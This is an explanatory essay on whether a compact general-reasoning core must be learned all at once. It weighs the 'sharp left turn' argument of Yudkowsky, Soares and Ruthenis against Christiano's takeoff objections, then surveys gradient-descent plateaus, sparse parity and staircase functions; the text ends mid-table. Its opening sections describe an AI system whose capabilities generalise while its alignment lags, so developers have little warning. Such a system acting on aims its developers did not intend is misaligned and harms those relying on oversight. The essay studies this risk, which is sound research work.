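# Must a compact general algorithm be learned all at once?

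## The claim that a compact core must arrive at once, and the terms it uses

Artificial neural networks acquire their abilities through training, a long series of small automatic adjustments. Some abilities grow steadily during training, while others are absent for most of it and then appear within a short period. A group of writers on AI risk expects general reasoning, the capacity to work out what to do in an unfamiliar field, to appear abruptly. They think it rests on a single short algorithm, so a system in training will lack it altogether and then have it. The best-known members of the group are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Thane Ruthenis, who also writes on AI alignment, has stated the idea most explicitly. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is a prominent critic. The dispute matters to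 all of them because a sudden change would leave developers little time to notice that a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or follows rules other than those they intended.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers that encode a text or an image, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. The multipliers are called weights, and nobody sets them by hand. OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights and its successor GPT-3 has 175 billion, according to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

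Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that prediction is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and 0 for a probability of 1. The model's overall loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text.

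Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight, the training program uses calculus to compute a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The gradient is the list of all these slopes. The program moves each weight slightly against its slope, recomputes the slopes, and repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, w_new = w_old − η∇L(w_old), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η a small step size. The procedure is local, so if a change to the weights would lower the loss only in combination with ten other changes that haven't been made yet, its slope is close to zero and gradient descent mostly doesn't make it.

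Researchers who examine a trained network sometimes find a circuit, a set of weights that together perform an identifiable computation, such as carrying a digit in addition. To find out when a circuit formed, they need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developers saved at particular points in training.

Developers usually train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, and each prediction gets a graded score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate over sudden generality, describes the variant that developers use to teach step-by-step reasoning. They choose problems with known answers, or mathematical proofs that a program can check. The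 score is often just right or wrong, so a nearly correct answer can get the same score as nonsense.

### What "compact" means

Mathematicians measure the simplicity of an object by the length of its shortest full description. For a fixed programming language, the Kolmogorov complexity of x is K(x) = min{|p| : program p produces x}, where |p| is the length of p. Switching to another general-purpose language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, so the choice of language hardly matters for large objects. Here, a compact algorithm is one whose shortest full description is small compared with the range of problems it solves. For example, the instructions for long multiplication fit on a page and cover every pair of whole numbers, whereas a table of products for all pairs up to a million would need a trillion entries.

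The general core is the supposed compact algorithm behind reasoning across many domains. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* uses "compact" differently, to mean "not made of many narrow parts". Its compact hypothesis is that there are efficient general problem-solvers that are not assemblies of specialists, and that getting better at prediction in one field reliably makes a system better in others. The rival ensemble hypothesis is that general ability comes from combining many narrow problem-solvers, and that each new field has to be learned more or less separately. The post leans towards specialists for human perception at least, since damage to one region of the visual cortex can destroy a person's ability to tell faces apart while leaving object recognition intact.

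AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, illustrates the difference between the two senses. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favours the short ones, and chooses the action with the best expected reward. Its description fits in a few lines, but according to the post it is not compact in the non-composite sense. A short program can also generate specialists on demand, in which case the description is short but the working system is an ensemble. The difference affects whether the algorithm must be learned all at once, because a learner can add specialists one at a time, each useful by itself. From here on, "compact" refers to description length.

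### The argument and its three versions

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Reasoning across many domains rests on a compact algorithm, the general core.
2. An incomplete version of that algorithm gives little or no benefit.
3. So a system in training lacks the core and then has it, with no useful stage in between.

Yudkowsky bases the first premise on feedback. In a passage of his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, reprinted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he writes that questions such as what the environment is like, and how to find out, have something like a single answer. He says a simple training loop will push learners towards that answer, because wrong beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which raise the loss. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, he also claims that some small additions to a design open up a great many domains at once. His main evidence is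 the comparison of humans with chimpanzees.

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), describes good reasoning as an "attractor well". Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, and those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as countless facts about bags of apples share the laws of arithmetic. A system that training pushes far enough slides into the well. Its capabilities then start to generalise widely and its alignment does not keep up. Soares calls this point the sharp left turn, and says explicitly that he does not mean an AI rewriting its own code.

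Thane Ruthenis (2023) makes the strictest version of the claim in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, where he says that general intelligence is binary and a system has it or does not, "with nothing in-between". By general intelligence he means, roughly, a component that takes in an unfamiliar environment and quickly derives guidelines for acting well in it, without much trial and error. He warns that he does not speak for Yudkowsky or Soares, who may reject this framing. He offers two analogies to make the idea less strange. The first is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough memory and time. A system either has this ability or lacks it, and very little machinery is enough to get it. The second is probability theory, where a few reasonable demands on a reasoner determine a unique set of inference rules that anything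 reasoning correctly must follow.

Ruthenis then distinguishes two moments that much of the later discussion blurs together. The core forms at what he calls the mechanistic discontinuity, slightly before its power shows in what the system can do. A new core may have little computing capacity to work with. The rest of the system may seldom use it or may direct it poorly, and older rules of thumb may override it. For a while, the system would contain general intelligence but act much as it did before. Ruthenis thinks this period could be very short, perhaps a few steps of a single training run, because present-day models already have far more computing power and stored knowledge than a minimal core would need, and a new core could use all of it at once.

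### Where the logic is weak

Description length is a property of the finished program, so we can't infer from it how a learner got there or how well a partial version performs. Some very short rules can be learned by degrees. For example, if a weather rule averages today's temperature with the usual temperature for the date, a learner who has found only one of the two terms already forecasts better than chance. Some long things have to come all at once. A password of forty random characters has no description shorter than itself, yet thirty-nine correct characters don't unlock anything. Short rules also differ from one another in this respect. The sum of half a list narrows down the total, but the parity of half a list (whether its count of ones is odd or even) gives no hint of the parity of the whole.

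A short algorithm can also take a long time to find. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* gives an example, though for another purpose. For decades, most neural networks used an S-shaped function called a sigmoid inside their units, and the much simpler ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces all others with zero, caught on only later. This is a reason to think a simple core might arrive late, but not that it would arrive suddenly.

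The argument therefore depends on premise 2, which raises a problem when the learner is gradient descent. If an incomplete core gave exactly no benefit, as the strict reading says, there would be no slope towards the core, and training would assemble it only by luck. Defenders need the weaker reading, on which a partial core helps a little and so creates a slope, however faint. Ruthenis seems to accept this. He writes that gradient descent builds the machinery gradually and that the parts then snap together on completion, which is hard to reconcile with a partial version that does not reduce the loss at all.

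The views of Yudkowsky and Soares fit premise 2 even less well. If wrong predictions raise the loss, then somewhat less wrong ones raise it less, so the feedback Yudkowsky describes comes in degrees. Soares himself remarks that a system need not fall far into the well to do impressive things, and that humans, who outdo chimpanzees at so much, are still not very "lawful" reasoners in an absolute sense. On his account, then, a system can have only part of the core and still benefit greatly from it. In these passages, both men argue that training would end up at good general reasoning, but neither argues that partial progress toward it would be useless.

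A better form of the premise is that each part of the core might first be useful for some other job, with memory serving recall and planning serving a handful of familiar tasks, until one last connection lets them work together on anything. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests something close to this when it describes many factors that must all be good enough before the whole works. Ruthenis allows that the core may grow out of an earlier planning module. On this reading, the incomplete core is useful for some tasks, so gradient descent would tend to build every part, and the last connection could still form quickly. This is coherent, but it depends on how the particular algorithm decomposes, which one cannot infer from its length.

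Turing-completeness shows that a property can be all-or-nothing and still take little machinery to achieve. But a commenter on Ruthenis's post, cfoster0, pointed out that even Rule 110 is Turing-complete, and it is just a row of cells that switch on or off according to a table with eight entries. A Turing-complete system can in principle run every program, but that doesn't make it good at anything, because somebody must still find the programs worth running. The commenter suggested that if minds resemble this, AI may have crossed the threshold long ago, perhaps with the recurrent neural networks of 1995, and all the later progress may have come from what the systems learned.

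A laptop falls just short of Turing-completeness because its memory is finite, but this makes no practical difference. A defender can answer that general intelligence is more than Turing-completeness. On this view, it is a method of planning that works with any world model the system may construct, and it inherits the sharp boundary from the universality it needs. But AIXI is a planner of that sort, and no computer of any size could run it as defined, because no program can exactly weigh every computable hypothesis. Training rewards usefulness, which is separate from universality.

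Probability theory is an even worse fit. A reasoner can gain from being partly right even if there is only one right answer to converge on, as the loss defined earlier shows. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one landing heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. A coin drawn at random is tossed once and lands heads. By probability theory, the chance that it is the heads-favouring coin is now 0.8. A reasoner who says 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 on which coin it is, while one who ignores the toss and says 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. One who moves only halfway to the correct answer, to 0.65, has a loss of 0.55. Half the correct update thus gives about 72% of the available improvement. Ruthenis says that any departure from the axioms leads to a badly malfunctioning system, and it is true that a clever opponent can construct bets that an inconsistent reasoner is sure to lose. But gradient descent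 works on the loss, and the half-correct reasoner does rather well by that measure.

### "A slightly worse version comes first"

Christiano's objection is more general and does not depend on how networks learn. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. He predicted that world output will double over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within a single year. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a shorter statement of the case, he argues from history that inferior versions of a technology are easier to build and tend to come first, and he names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

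Christiano also replies to the idea of a universality threshold. He argues that engineers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so if universality is so valuable, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early. The first universal system will therefore be weak, and he expects AI to become universal long before it changes the world.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts the premise but argues that the conclusion does not follow. He says there is nearly always a precursor if you look hard enough, but a precursor with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little to earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. The precursor may also come too late to be useful; in one of his examples, it arrives two hours before the system it precedes.

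His favourite illustration is nuclear. In a pile of uranium, each neutron releases k further neutrons on average, and k rises smoothly as workers add material. Over ten thousand generations, a population of neutrons shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size at k = 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold at k = 1.001, though the physics is the same in both cases. The example does show that a slightly worse version can have a vastly smaller effect, but it fits poorly with premise 2, because k never jumps. Below the threshold, one starting neutron leads to 1/(1−k) neutrons in all, which is 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999, so anyone with a neutron counter can see the threshold approaching. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the same example and says that the changes in the brain during human ancestry also "weren't sudden". Yudkowsky and Soares can evidently make their case without a core that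 forms all at once.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Yudkowsky calls it very plausible that universality will first arrive in a system weaker than a human, which is much like Ruthenis's young, underpowered core. They dispute how long the weak stage lasts and whether anyone gets much use out of it. Christiano is not certain of his side. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. His objection also concerns the order in which people build things, so it does not establish whether, inside one training run, a partial core lowers the loss enough for gradient descent to build the rest at a steady pace.

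### Three senses of "sudden"

Much of the confusion comes from using "sudden" for three different events. A change is sudden in the weights when the internal mechanism forms in a small fraction of the training run. It is sudden in behaviour when measured performance jumps, whether or not the mechanism formed gradually. It is sudden between releases when one published model is far more capable than the one before, whatever happened during training.

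Ruthenis's mechanistic discontinuity is a claim about the weights, while the later moment he describes, when the power becomes visible, is about behaviour. The uranium pile is an analogy for behaviour only. Few people in the debate would deny that behaviour can jump while something underneath changes smoothly; *takes on takeoff* lists this among the points that are probably true and probably not central to the disagreement. Christiano's four-year doubling is even further removed from the weights, since it concerns the effect of products on the economy, and so it relates most closely to releases.

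An invented case shows how the three can differ. A company trains a model for 100,000 steps, during which it learns to find the quickest route through a railway timetable. A circuit that searches through connections grows at an even rate from step 20,000 to step 80,000. Until about step 70,000, a cruder method, naming the busiest interchange, still determines most of the answers. Then the circuit's contribution becomes the larger of the two, and the share of correct answers rises from 10% to 90% within a thousand steps. The weights have changed gradually, but the behaviour has changed suddenly. Customers notice little difference, because the company's previous model went through the same transition in training a year earlier and already answered 88% correctly. If the company had stopped that earlier run at step 65,000, customers would have seen accuracy jump from 10% to 90% between the two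 models, even though nothing about the second run had changed.

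## When gradient descent can build a mechanism out of several parts

Gradient descent can build a mechanism whose parts only work together. With small steps, it moves downhill, so every intermediate stage must lower the loss at least slightly. All the parts can be present at once but very weak, rather than being finished one at a time, and the slope is then tiny but not zero.

### A product of parts

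Suppose a mechanism has k parts with strengths a1, …, ak, where 0 means absent and 1 means complete. The network's output is the product P = a1·a2·…·ak, the correct output is 1, and the loss is L = ½(1 − P)². If any part is absent, P is zero no matter how strong the others are.

The slope of the loss for part i is

∂L/∂ai = −(1 − P) × (the product of all the other strengths).

In the limit of very small steps, ai therefore grows at the rate (1 − P) × (the product of the others). Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.001 one unit is a thousand steps. Each part improves at a speed that depends on how good the others are, and if two parts are exactly zero, nothing ever moves. When all the parts have the same strength s, the product of the others is s^(k−1) and P is s^k, which gives

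ds/dt = s^(k−1)(1 − s^k).

Suppose s starts at 0.01, as if the random initial weights contained a faint trace of each part. While s is small, the last factor is close to 1, so the wait for three or more parts is about 1/((k−2)·0.01^(k−2)) units. That is 100 for k = 3 and 5,000 for k = 4. For k = 2 the wait is only about 4. The table gives more exact values and includes an extra row for a mechanism with one weak part and the rest complete.

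| Parts that start at 0.01 | Time until output reaches 10% | Further time until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the rest complete) | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4,999 | 1.8 |

The rise takes about two units in every row, but the wait before it grows enormously. Someone who watched only the four-part mechanism's output would see nothing for 5,000 units and then a nearly complete mechanism two units later.

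Yet s, the strength of each part, grows smoothly throughout. The output jumps because the parts are multiplied together. With three parts, s doubles in the first 50 units and reaches 0.1, ten times its starting value, after 90. By then the loss has fallen by only 0.2%.

Smooth growth can still be very uneven. With four parts, s takes 4,950 units to reach 0.1 and covers nearly all the remaining distance in the next fifty. This mechanism is sudden in the weights as well as in behaviour if we measure its absolute strength, but not if we count doublings, since the first doubling comes at 3,750 units, three-quarters of the way through the wait.

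The model assumes that weak parts give a weak output. If the output were 1 when every strength exceeded 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the slope at 0.01 would be exactly zero and training would never start. The training time also grows very quickly as parts are added. Ten parts starting at 0.01 would need more than 10^15 units of time, so in practice training would never build the mechanism.

### Joint growth in real networks

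Real networks show the same scaling as the product model, with small layers in place of weak parts. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies networks whose first r layers start with weights of a small size ε while the other layers start at ordinary size. The paper proves that the length of the first plateau does not depend on ε when r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) when r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. Adding layers of ordinary size changes this length only by a constant factor. The paper's formula also predicted escape times on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The formula requires the correct answer to have some straightforward correlation with the inputs from the start, and parity does not meet this condition.

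A more direct test is to give a network some of the parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small two-layer transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on an artificial task that needs a circuit for copying from earlier in the input. They forced chosen steps of the circuit to be correct throughout training. Normally the abrupt drop in the loss lasted about 200,000 iterations. When they supplied the first layer's contribution, the drop still occurred but lasted only about 75,000 iterations. When they supplied everything except the final copying step, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau. They concluded that the plateau came from three interacting pieces, and explained it using a model that multiplies three parts together.

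*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) analyses the wait during training near certain saddles, which are points where the gradient vanishes although some direction still leads to lower loss. Near such a point, the small weights stay small for a long time, but their direction settles, so a part can take on its eventual shape well before it is strong enough to affect the output. The proof covers idealised, continuous gradient descent in networks where multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Training may pass through several plateaus in a row, but the theorem covers only one saddle at a time.

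### Parts that another task has already built

Now suppose that three of the four parts already exist because another task uses them and keeps them in place. The remaining part grows at the rate 1 − a, so a = 1 − 0.99e^(−t), and it reaches 90% after ln 9.9, or about 2.3 units, compared with 5,000 for building all four together. Growth is fastest at the start, so there is no plateau. If only two parts already existed, the total would still be below six units.

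Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found an effect of this kind in small networks. Their composite task was to compute the parity of 16 bits. They divided the bits into four groups of four, and computing each group's parity was a simpler task. When the training data included the simpler tasks as well as the composite one, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, usually within 200 million examples. When the data contained only the composite task, none of 40 learned it within two billion examples. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster and somewhat more reliably than networks with one, which fits the explanation that the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text.

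The tasks need not contain one another so neatly. *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2024) trained transformers to infer a hidden rule from examples in the input, which is called in-context learning. One rule was the parity of two bits out of ten. Models trained on this task alone stayed on a plateau for more than a million steps. The plateau lasted 26,500 steps on average when they trained on one other task as well, and 2,300 when they trained on five others, even though each task then supplied only a sixth of the examples in a batch. The plateau for linear regression also shortened, from 35,600 steps to 1,900.

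Kim and colleagues tested whether the tasks shared a part by saving networks just as they left the plateau on one task and then training them on another. The second plateau was shorter. The shared part remains unidentified. Networks that had learned to look up earlier occurrences of the current item, an obvious candidate, gained no significant head start. Training first on one task, which uses sequences from a randomly generated machine, shortened the plateaus on the other tasks, but training first on those tasks did not shorten the plateau on this one.

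A ready-made part can also become too specialised to reuse. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, gave small transformers two labelled handwritten characters and asked for the label of a third. A network can copy the label from the matching example, or it can remember which label belongs to the character and check whether that label is present. On data where only the copying strategy works, networks got stuck on a long plateau. They learned quickly when given the second layer from a network that had ended up using the remembering strategy. In a stricter test, the second layer came from a network that had seen only data suited to remembering. It helped if the researchers took it after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences, but not earlier or later.

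Larger language models also reuse parts across tasks. Merullo and colleagues (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence with the circuit that names the colour of an object in a list. About 78% of the attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) in these circuits were shared. They studied a finished model, so the overlap doesn't show whether one circuit developed first and made the other task easier to learn. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews this work and cautions against assuming that parts will, or won't, be reused in a new setting.

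Reuse is the most favourable route to the general core. Next-token prediction trains a network on many different tasks, so most of the core's parts may already be strong when the last connection starts to form. That connection could then form fast, as in the first row of the table, but the system would have been using the other parts for some time.

### Large models, noise and weight penalties

A large model contains many candidate versions of each part, and some start stronger than others. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* reports that networks learned faster because they used several heads for the same job, although one would have been enough for the task.

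How much lucky starting strengths help depends on how the parts are connected. If starting strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, one part in 44 starts at 0.02 or more. If all four parts started that strong, the four-part wait would fall to about 1,250 units. When parts can connect only within their own candidate mechanism, this happens in one candidate in 3.7 million. When any version of a part can connect to any version of the others, a few dozen versions of each are enough, and the transformers in that experiment had many-to-many connections between layers. But a fourfold saving would still leave the wait too long for a mechanism with ten weak parts. In Rawal and DeWeese's theorem, extra width changes the constant factor but not the dependence on ε.

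Gradient noise might also help. Training programs estimate the slope from a random batch of examples, so every step contains some random error, which can nudge parts that are stuck at exactly zero. With two parts, a nudge of size δ to both lowers the loss by about δ². With four parts, the gain is only δ⁴, or one hundred-millionth for δ = 0.01. Rawal and DeWeese point out that the theorems on quick escape through noise assume the loss curves downwards in some direction, and the saddles that take a long time to escape can be too flat for that. Their predicted escape times also remained accurate when they trained with random batches.

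Developers often regularise training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It moves weights even where the data provide no slope, and it can favour a compact solution by shrinking a bulky rival, but it also shrinks weak parts. Adding a penalty of ½λ(a1² + … + ak²) to the product model changes the equation to ds/dt = s^(k−1)(1 − s^k) − λs, so a weak part now grows only if s^(k−2) is greater than λ. If the parts start at 0.01, any λ above 0.01 stops a three-part mechanism from forming, and λ = 0.0002 is enough to stop a four-part one. Similarly, Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) proved in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* that weight decay can turn the all-zero state into a local minimum with a high loss in networks that have more than one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions between layers. Networks with a single hidden layer, which correspond to k = 2, behave differently.

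### Evolving programs with and without stepping stones

Biologists have long faced a similar puzzle about complex organs, and a computer experiment let them examine every intermediate stage. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied populations of small self-copying programs. Each run began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could only reproduce. Copying introduced random errors, and the programs competed for processing time.

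A program could earn more processing time by reading strings of 32 bits and outputting a correct logical combination of them. Performing the simplest of the nine rewarded functions doubled the rate at which a program earned processing time. Performing the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ, and a program that got even one bit wrong received no reward for it. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

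With all the simpler functions rewarded, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers then withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in every combination, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, with at least one success for each combination. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, although those populations tried more variants on average. So the programs needed rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one. Similarly, showing that one proposed precursor of the general core is useless would not rule out learning the core gradually.

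In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by one mutation, and in the other four by two. In the population that the researchers traced in detail, that first program had 60 instructions, of which 35 were essential to EQU and 22 of those were also essential to simpler functions. EQU appeared in a single generation, but 34 of the 35 instructions behind it were already there. This is close to the reading of the compact-core argument in which one last connection joins parts that each had other uses.

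Some of the steps were harmful when they occurred. In that population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs carried it, but one of their descendants acquired EQU with the next mutation. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Five of the 23 populations had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU, and in three of these EQU depended on it.

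In their commentary on the experiment, *Evolution*, Barton and Zuidema (2003) found this less surprising than it looks. A mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s survives for about 1/s generations, during which a second mutation may rescue it. If the two occur at rates µ1 and µ2, useful pairs arise at a rate of about µ1µ2/s. The programs mutated often, so such pairs were reasonably common. In most real organisms, mutation rates are too low for this to happen often.

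Gradient descent could not have followed that path. It adjusts one network, so a rare, damaged variant can't survive beside thousands of healthy ones until a second change repairs it. Large steps and random batches do sometimes raise the loss, but nothing in the procedure preserves a change that halves performance. Gradient descent does better than mutation when the slope is very faint. With four parts each at 0.01, the slope on each is one in a million, but gradient descent still strengthens all four at once. Mutation would need a separate lucky error for each part, and in a population of 3,600, chance would outweigh such a small benefit. The programs had no slope towards EQU anyway, because a nearly correct string earned nothing. A language model in pretraining gets a graded score, so even a faint version of a mechanism can lower its loss.

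## Sparse parity and staircase functions: short rules with and without learnable first steps

A graded score helps a learner only if a partly correct rule predicts better than chance. Sparse parity is a short rule, but a partly correct version of it predicts no better than chance. Staircase functions are also built from parities and take slightly longer to describe, yet a network can learn them one piece at a time.

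### A rule that fits in fourteen bits

In sparse parity, each input is a string of n random bits, each written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of the bits at k fixed, secret positions, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1 and −1 otherwise. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50·49·48/6 = 19,600 possible choices of positions, so about 14 bits of information are enough to specify one and determine the labels of all 2^50 inputs, about a million billion.

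A learner that has found two of the three positions still can't beat chance, because flipping the third bit flips the label. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the learner guesses all three positions, each of the 19,599 wrong guesses scores 50%, whether it has two correct positions or none.

The learner has enough data to identify the rule. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so the expected number left after 30 examples is 19,599/2^30, or about 0.00002. A program that checked every candidate would almost certainly find the rule. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination (the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations) finds it from roughly n examples in about n³ operations, even when k is large.

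Sparse parity is hard for learners that work with averages. In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced, a learner asks for the average of some quantity over the data instead of looking at individual examples, and the answer may be wrong by up to τ. Because parities are uncorrelated with one another, any one quantity can correlate above τ with at most 1/τ² parities, so each answer gives information about only a few candidates. As a result, according to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), a learner that makes T queries can succeed only if T/τ² is at least of order n^k. For n = 50, n^k is 125,000 when k = 3 and about 10^17 when k = 10.

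A gradient is also an average over examples with some random error, so the limit applies to gradient descent on ordinary networks. Contrived networks can avoid this limit by imitating other algorithms. When the secret set can be any subset of the n positions, the work required grows exponentially with n. A forum post, *The subset parity learning problem*, compares the learner to a treasure hunter whose device shows "warmer" or "colder" almost entirely at random.

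### How gradient descent finds the bits

Barak and colleagues tested ordinary training on strings of n = 10, 20 and 30 bits, with k from 2 to 4. They used fifteen main configurations, including two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units and single neurons with oscillating response curves. They also trained small transformers, which were less reliable. With a suitable learning rate, every main configuration learned each problem perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. In nearly all of these configurations, the loss stayed flat for most of the run and then fell abruptly. On small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k.

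Gradient descent can make progress even if all partial guesses look alike, because a hidden unit is not a guess at a parity. Suppose a ReLU unit's weights all start at 1 and the loss is minus the label times the output. The unit is active when the input has more +1s than −1s. The slope of the loss for weight i is minus the average of y·xi, counting inputs on which the unit is inactive as zero. If position i is relevant, xi cancels its own copy inside the label y, which leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If position i is irrelevant, y·xi is a product of k + 1 bits. The unit's being active correlates slightly with both products, but more strongly with the shorter one.

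Barak and colleagues call this difference the Fourier gap. For 51 bits and k = 4, the slope is about 0.0011 for a relevant weight and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one. One would have to average about 380,000 examples to bring the random error down to 0.0011, the size of the larger slope. The gap shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so finding the relevant bits this way takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. The search still needs many examples, but the difference in slopes guides it from the first step.

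Training can accumulate this signal over many small batches. In a simplified picture, the signal moves a relevant weight by a distance proportional to the number of steps t, while random errors move it by a distance proportional only to √t. The progress measure in these experiments is the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value. It rises throughout the plateau, faster than random drift would explain. Researchers can compute it without knowing the secret bits, which matters if they want to use it as a warning. The loss begins to fall only once the relevant weights have outgrown all the irrelevant ones, so behaviour changes suddenly even though the weights have been moving towards that change for the whole run.

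Barak and colleagues also proved that a plateau must occur in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each taken over its own block of the input. This network behaves much like the earlier product of parts. When k is 3 or more, the share of training time during which its error is at least 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get longer. The plateau depends on the network as well as on parity. In two-layer networks with 1,000 units that raise their input to the k-th power, the error fell steadily from the beginning.

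The Fourier gap directly accounts for the network's progress, and three results are hard to reconcile with the alternative that training finds the right bits by luck. First, a blind search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so about 67,000 of a million such searches would finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start in a million training runs. Second, runs that began from the same weights but used different random data took similar times. Third, widening the network should speed up a blind search by adding more searchers, but beyond a certain width it brought no further speed-up, even with three million units.

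The layers of a network don't have to become useful one at a time either. In another of these experiments, hidden units could only square their inputs, so one layer could multiply at most two bits. If the first layer were trained alone on a four-bit parity, its slope would be exactly zero. When the researchers trained two such layers together, on up to 30 input bits, all ten runs succeeded within 20,000 steps. The first layer had a nonzero slope because the second layer was already using its output, even though it used it poorly.

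More recent theory also supports the view that a path toward the rule can exist but take a great deal of computation to follow. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that a single neuron can identify any k-sparse parity from one gradient, provided that the error in the gradient is less than half the gap between relevant and irrelevant positions. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers the parity of all n bits in a model shaped like a binary tree, which can represent the rule by putting the same eight-entry table at every node. The paper rules out local minima that would trap training for good, but it also describes a half-learned state from which every downhill path has order at least n/2, meaning that a small move of size δ lowers the loss by only about δ^(n/2). With 50 bits and δ = 0.1, that is 10^−25, so ordinary training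 would not find a downhill path in any reasonable time.

### A staircase with the parity at the top

Now let the target be a number instead of a sign:

h = x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3.

The labels 1, 2 and 3 again stand for unknown positions among the n bits, and the last term is the three-bit parity. A function of this kind is a staircase if, for each of its products of two or more bits, it also contains the same product with exactly one bit removed. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) traces the definition to work from 2021.

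The three terms are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, so a learner that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of 3. Learning the first term lowers the error to 2, adding the second lowers it to 1, and adding the third lowers it to 0. If the target were x1x2x3 alone, the error would stay at 1 until the learner had found all three bits.

At the start of training, h correlates with x1 and with no other single bit, so the network learns to respond to x1. On inputs where x1 = +1, the target is 1 + x2 + x2x3, so x2 = +1 tends to raise it. On inputs where x1 = −1, every sign reverses, so x2 = +1 tends to lower it. The two effects cancel in an average over all inputs, which is why h does not correlate with x2 alone. A unit that already responds to x1 treats the two cases differently, so the loss now has a slope with respect to the weight on x2. Once the network also responds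 to x2, the same thing happens with x3. For example, where x1 and x2 are both +1, the target is 2 + x3.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare the four-bit versions. The staircase takes on the order of n steps to learn, while the parity takes on the order of n³ because the network has to find all four bits at once. The staircase is easier to learn even though it takes more bits to specify. In the three-bit case, the order of the bits matters for the staircase, so there are 50·49·48 = 117,600 candidates and naming one takes about 17 bits, three more than the parity needs.

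To cover the cases in between, Abbe and colleagues define the leap of a function. They write the function as a sum of products and count how many bits each product contains that no earlier product did. The leap is the largest of these counts, with the products ordered to make it as small as possible. They conjecture that training takes about n^max(leap−1, 1) steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

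| Target | Leap | Predicted steps | For n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1 | n | 100 |
| x1 + x1x2x3 | 2 | n | 100 |
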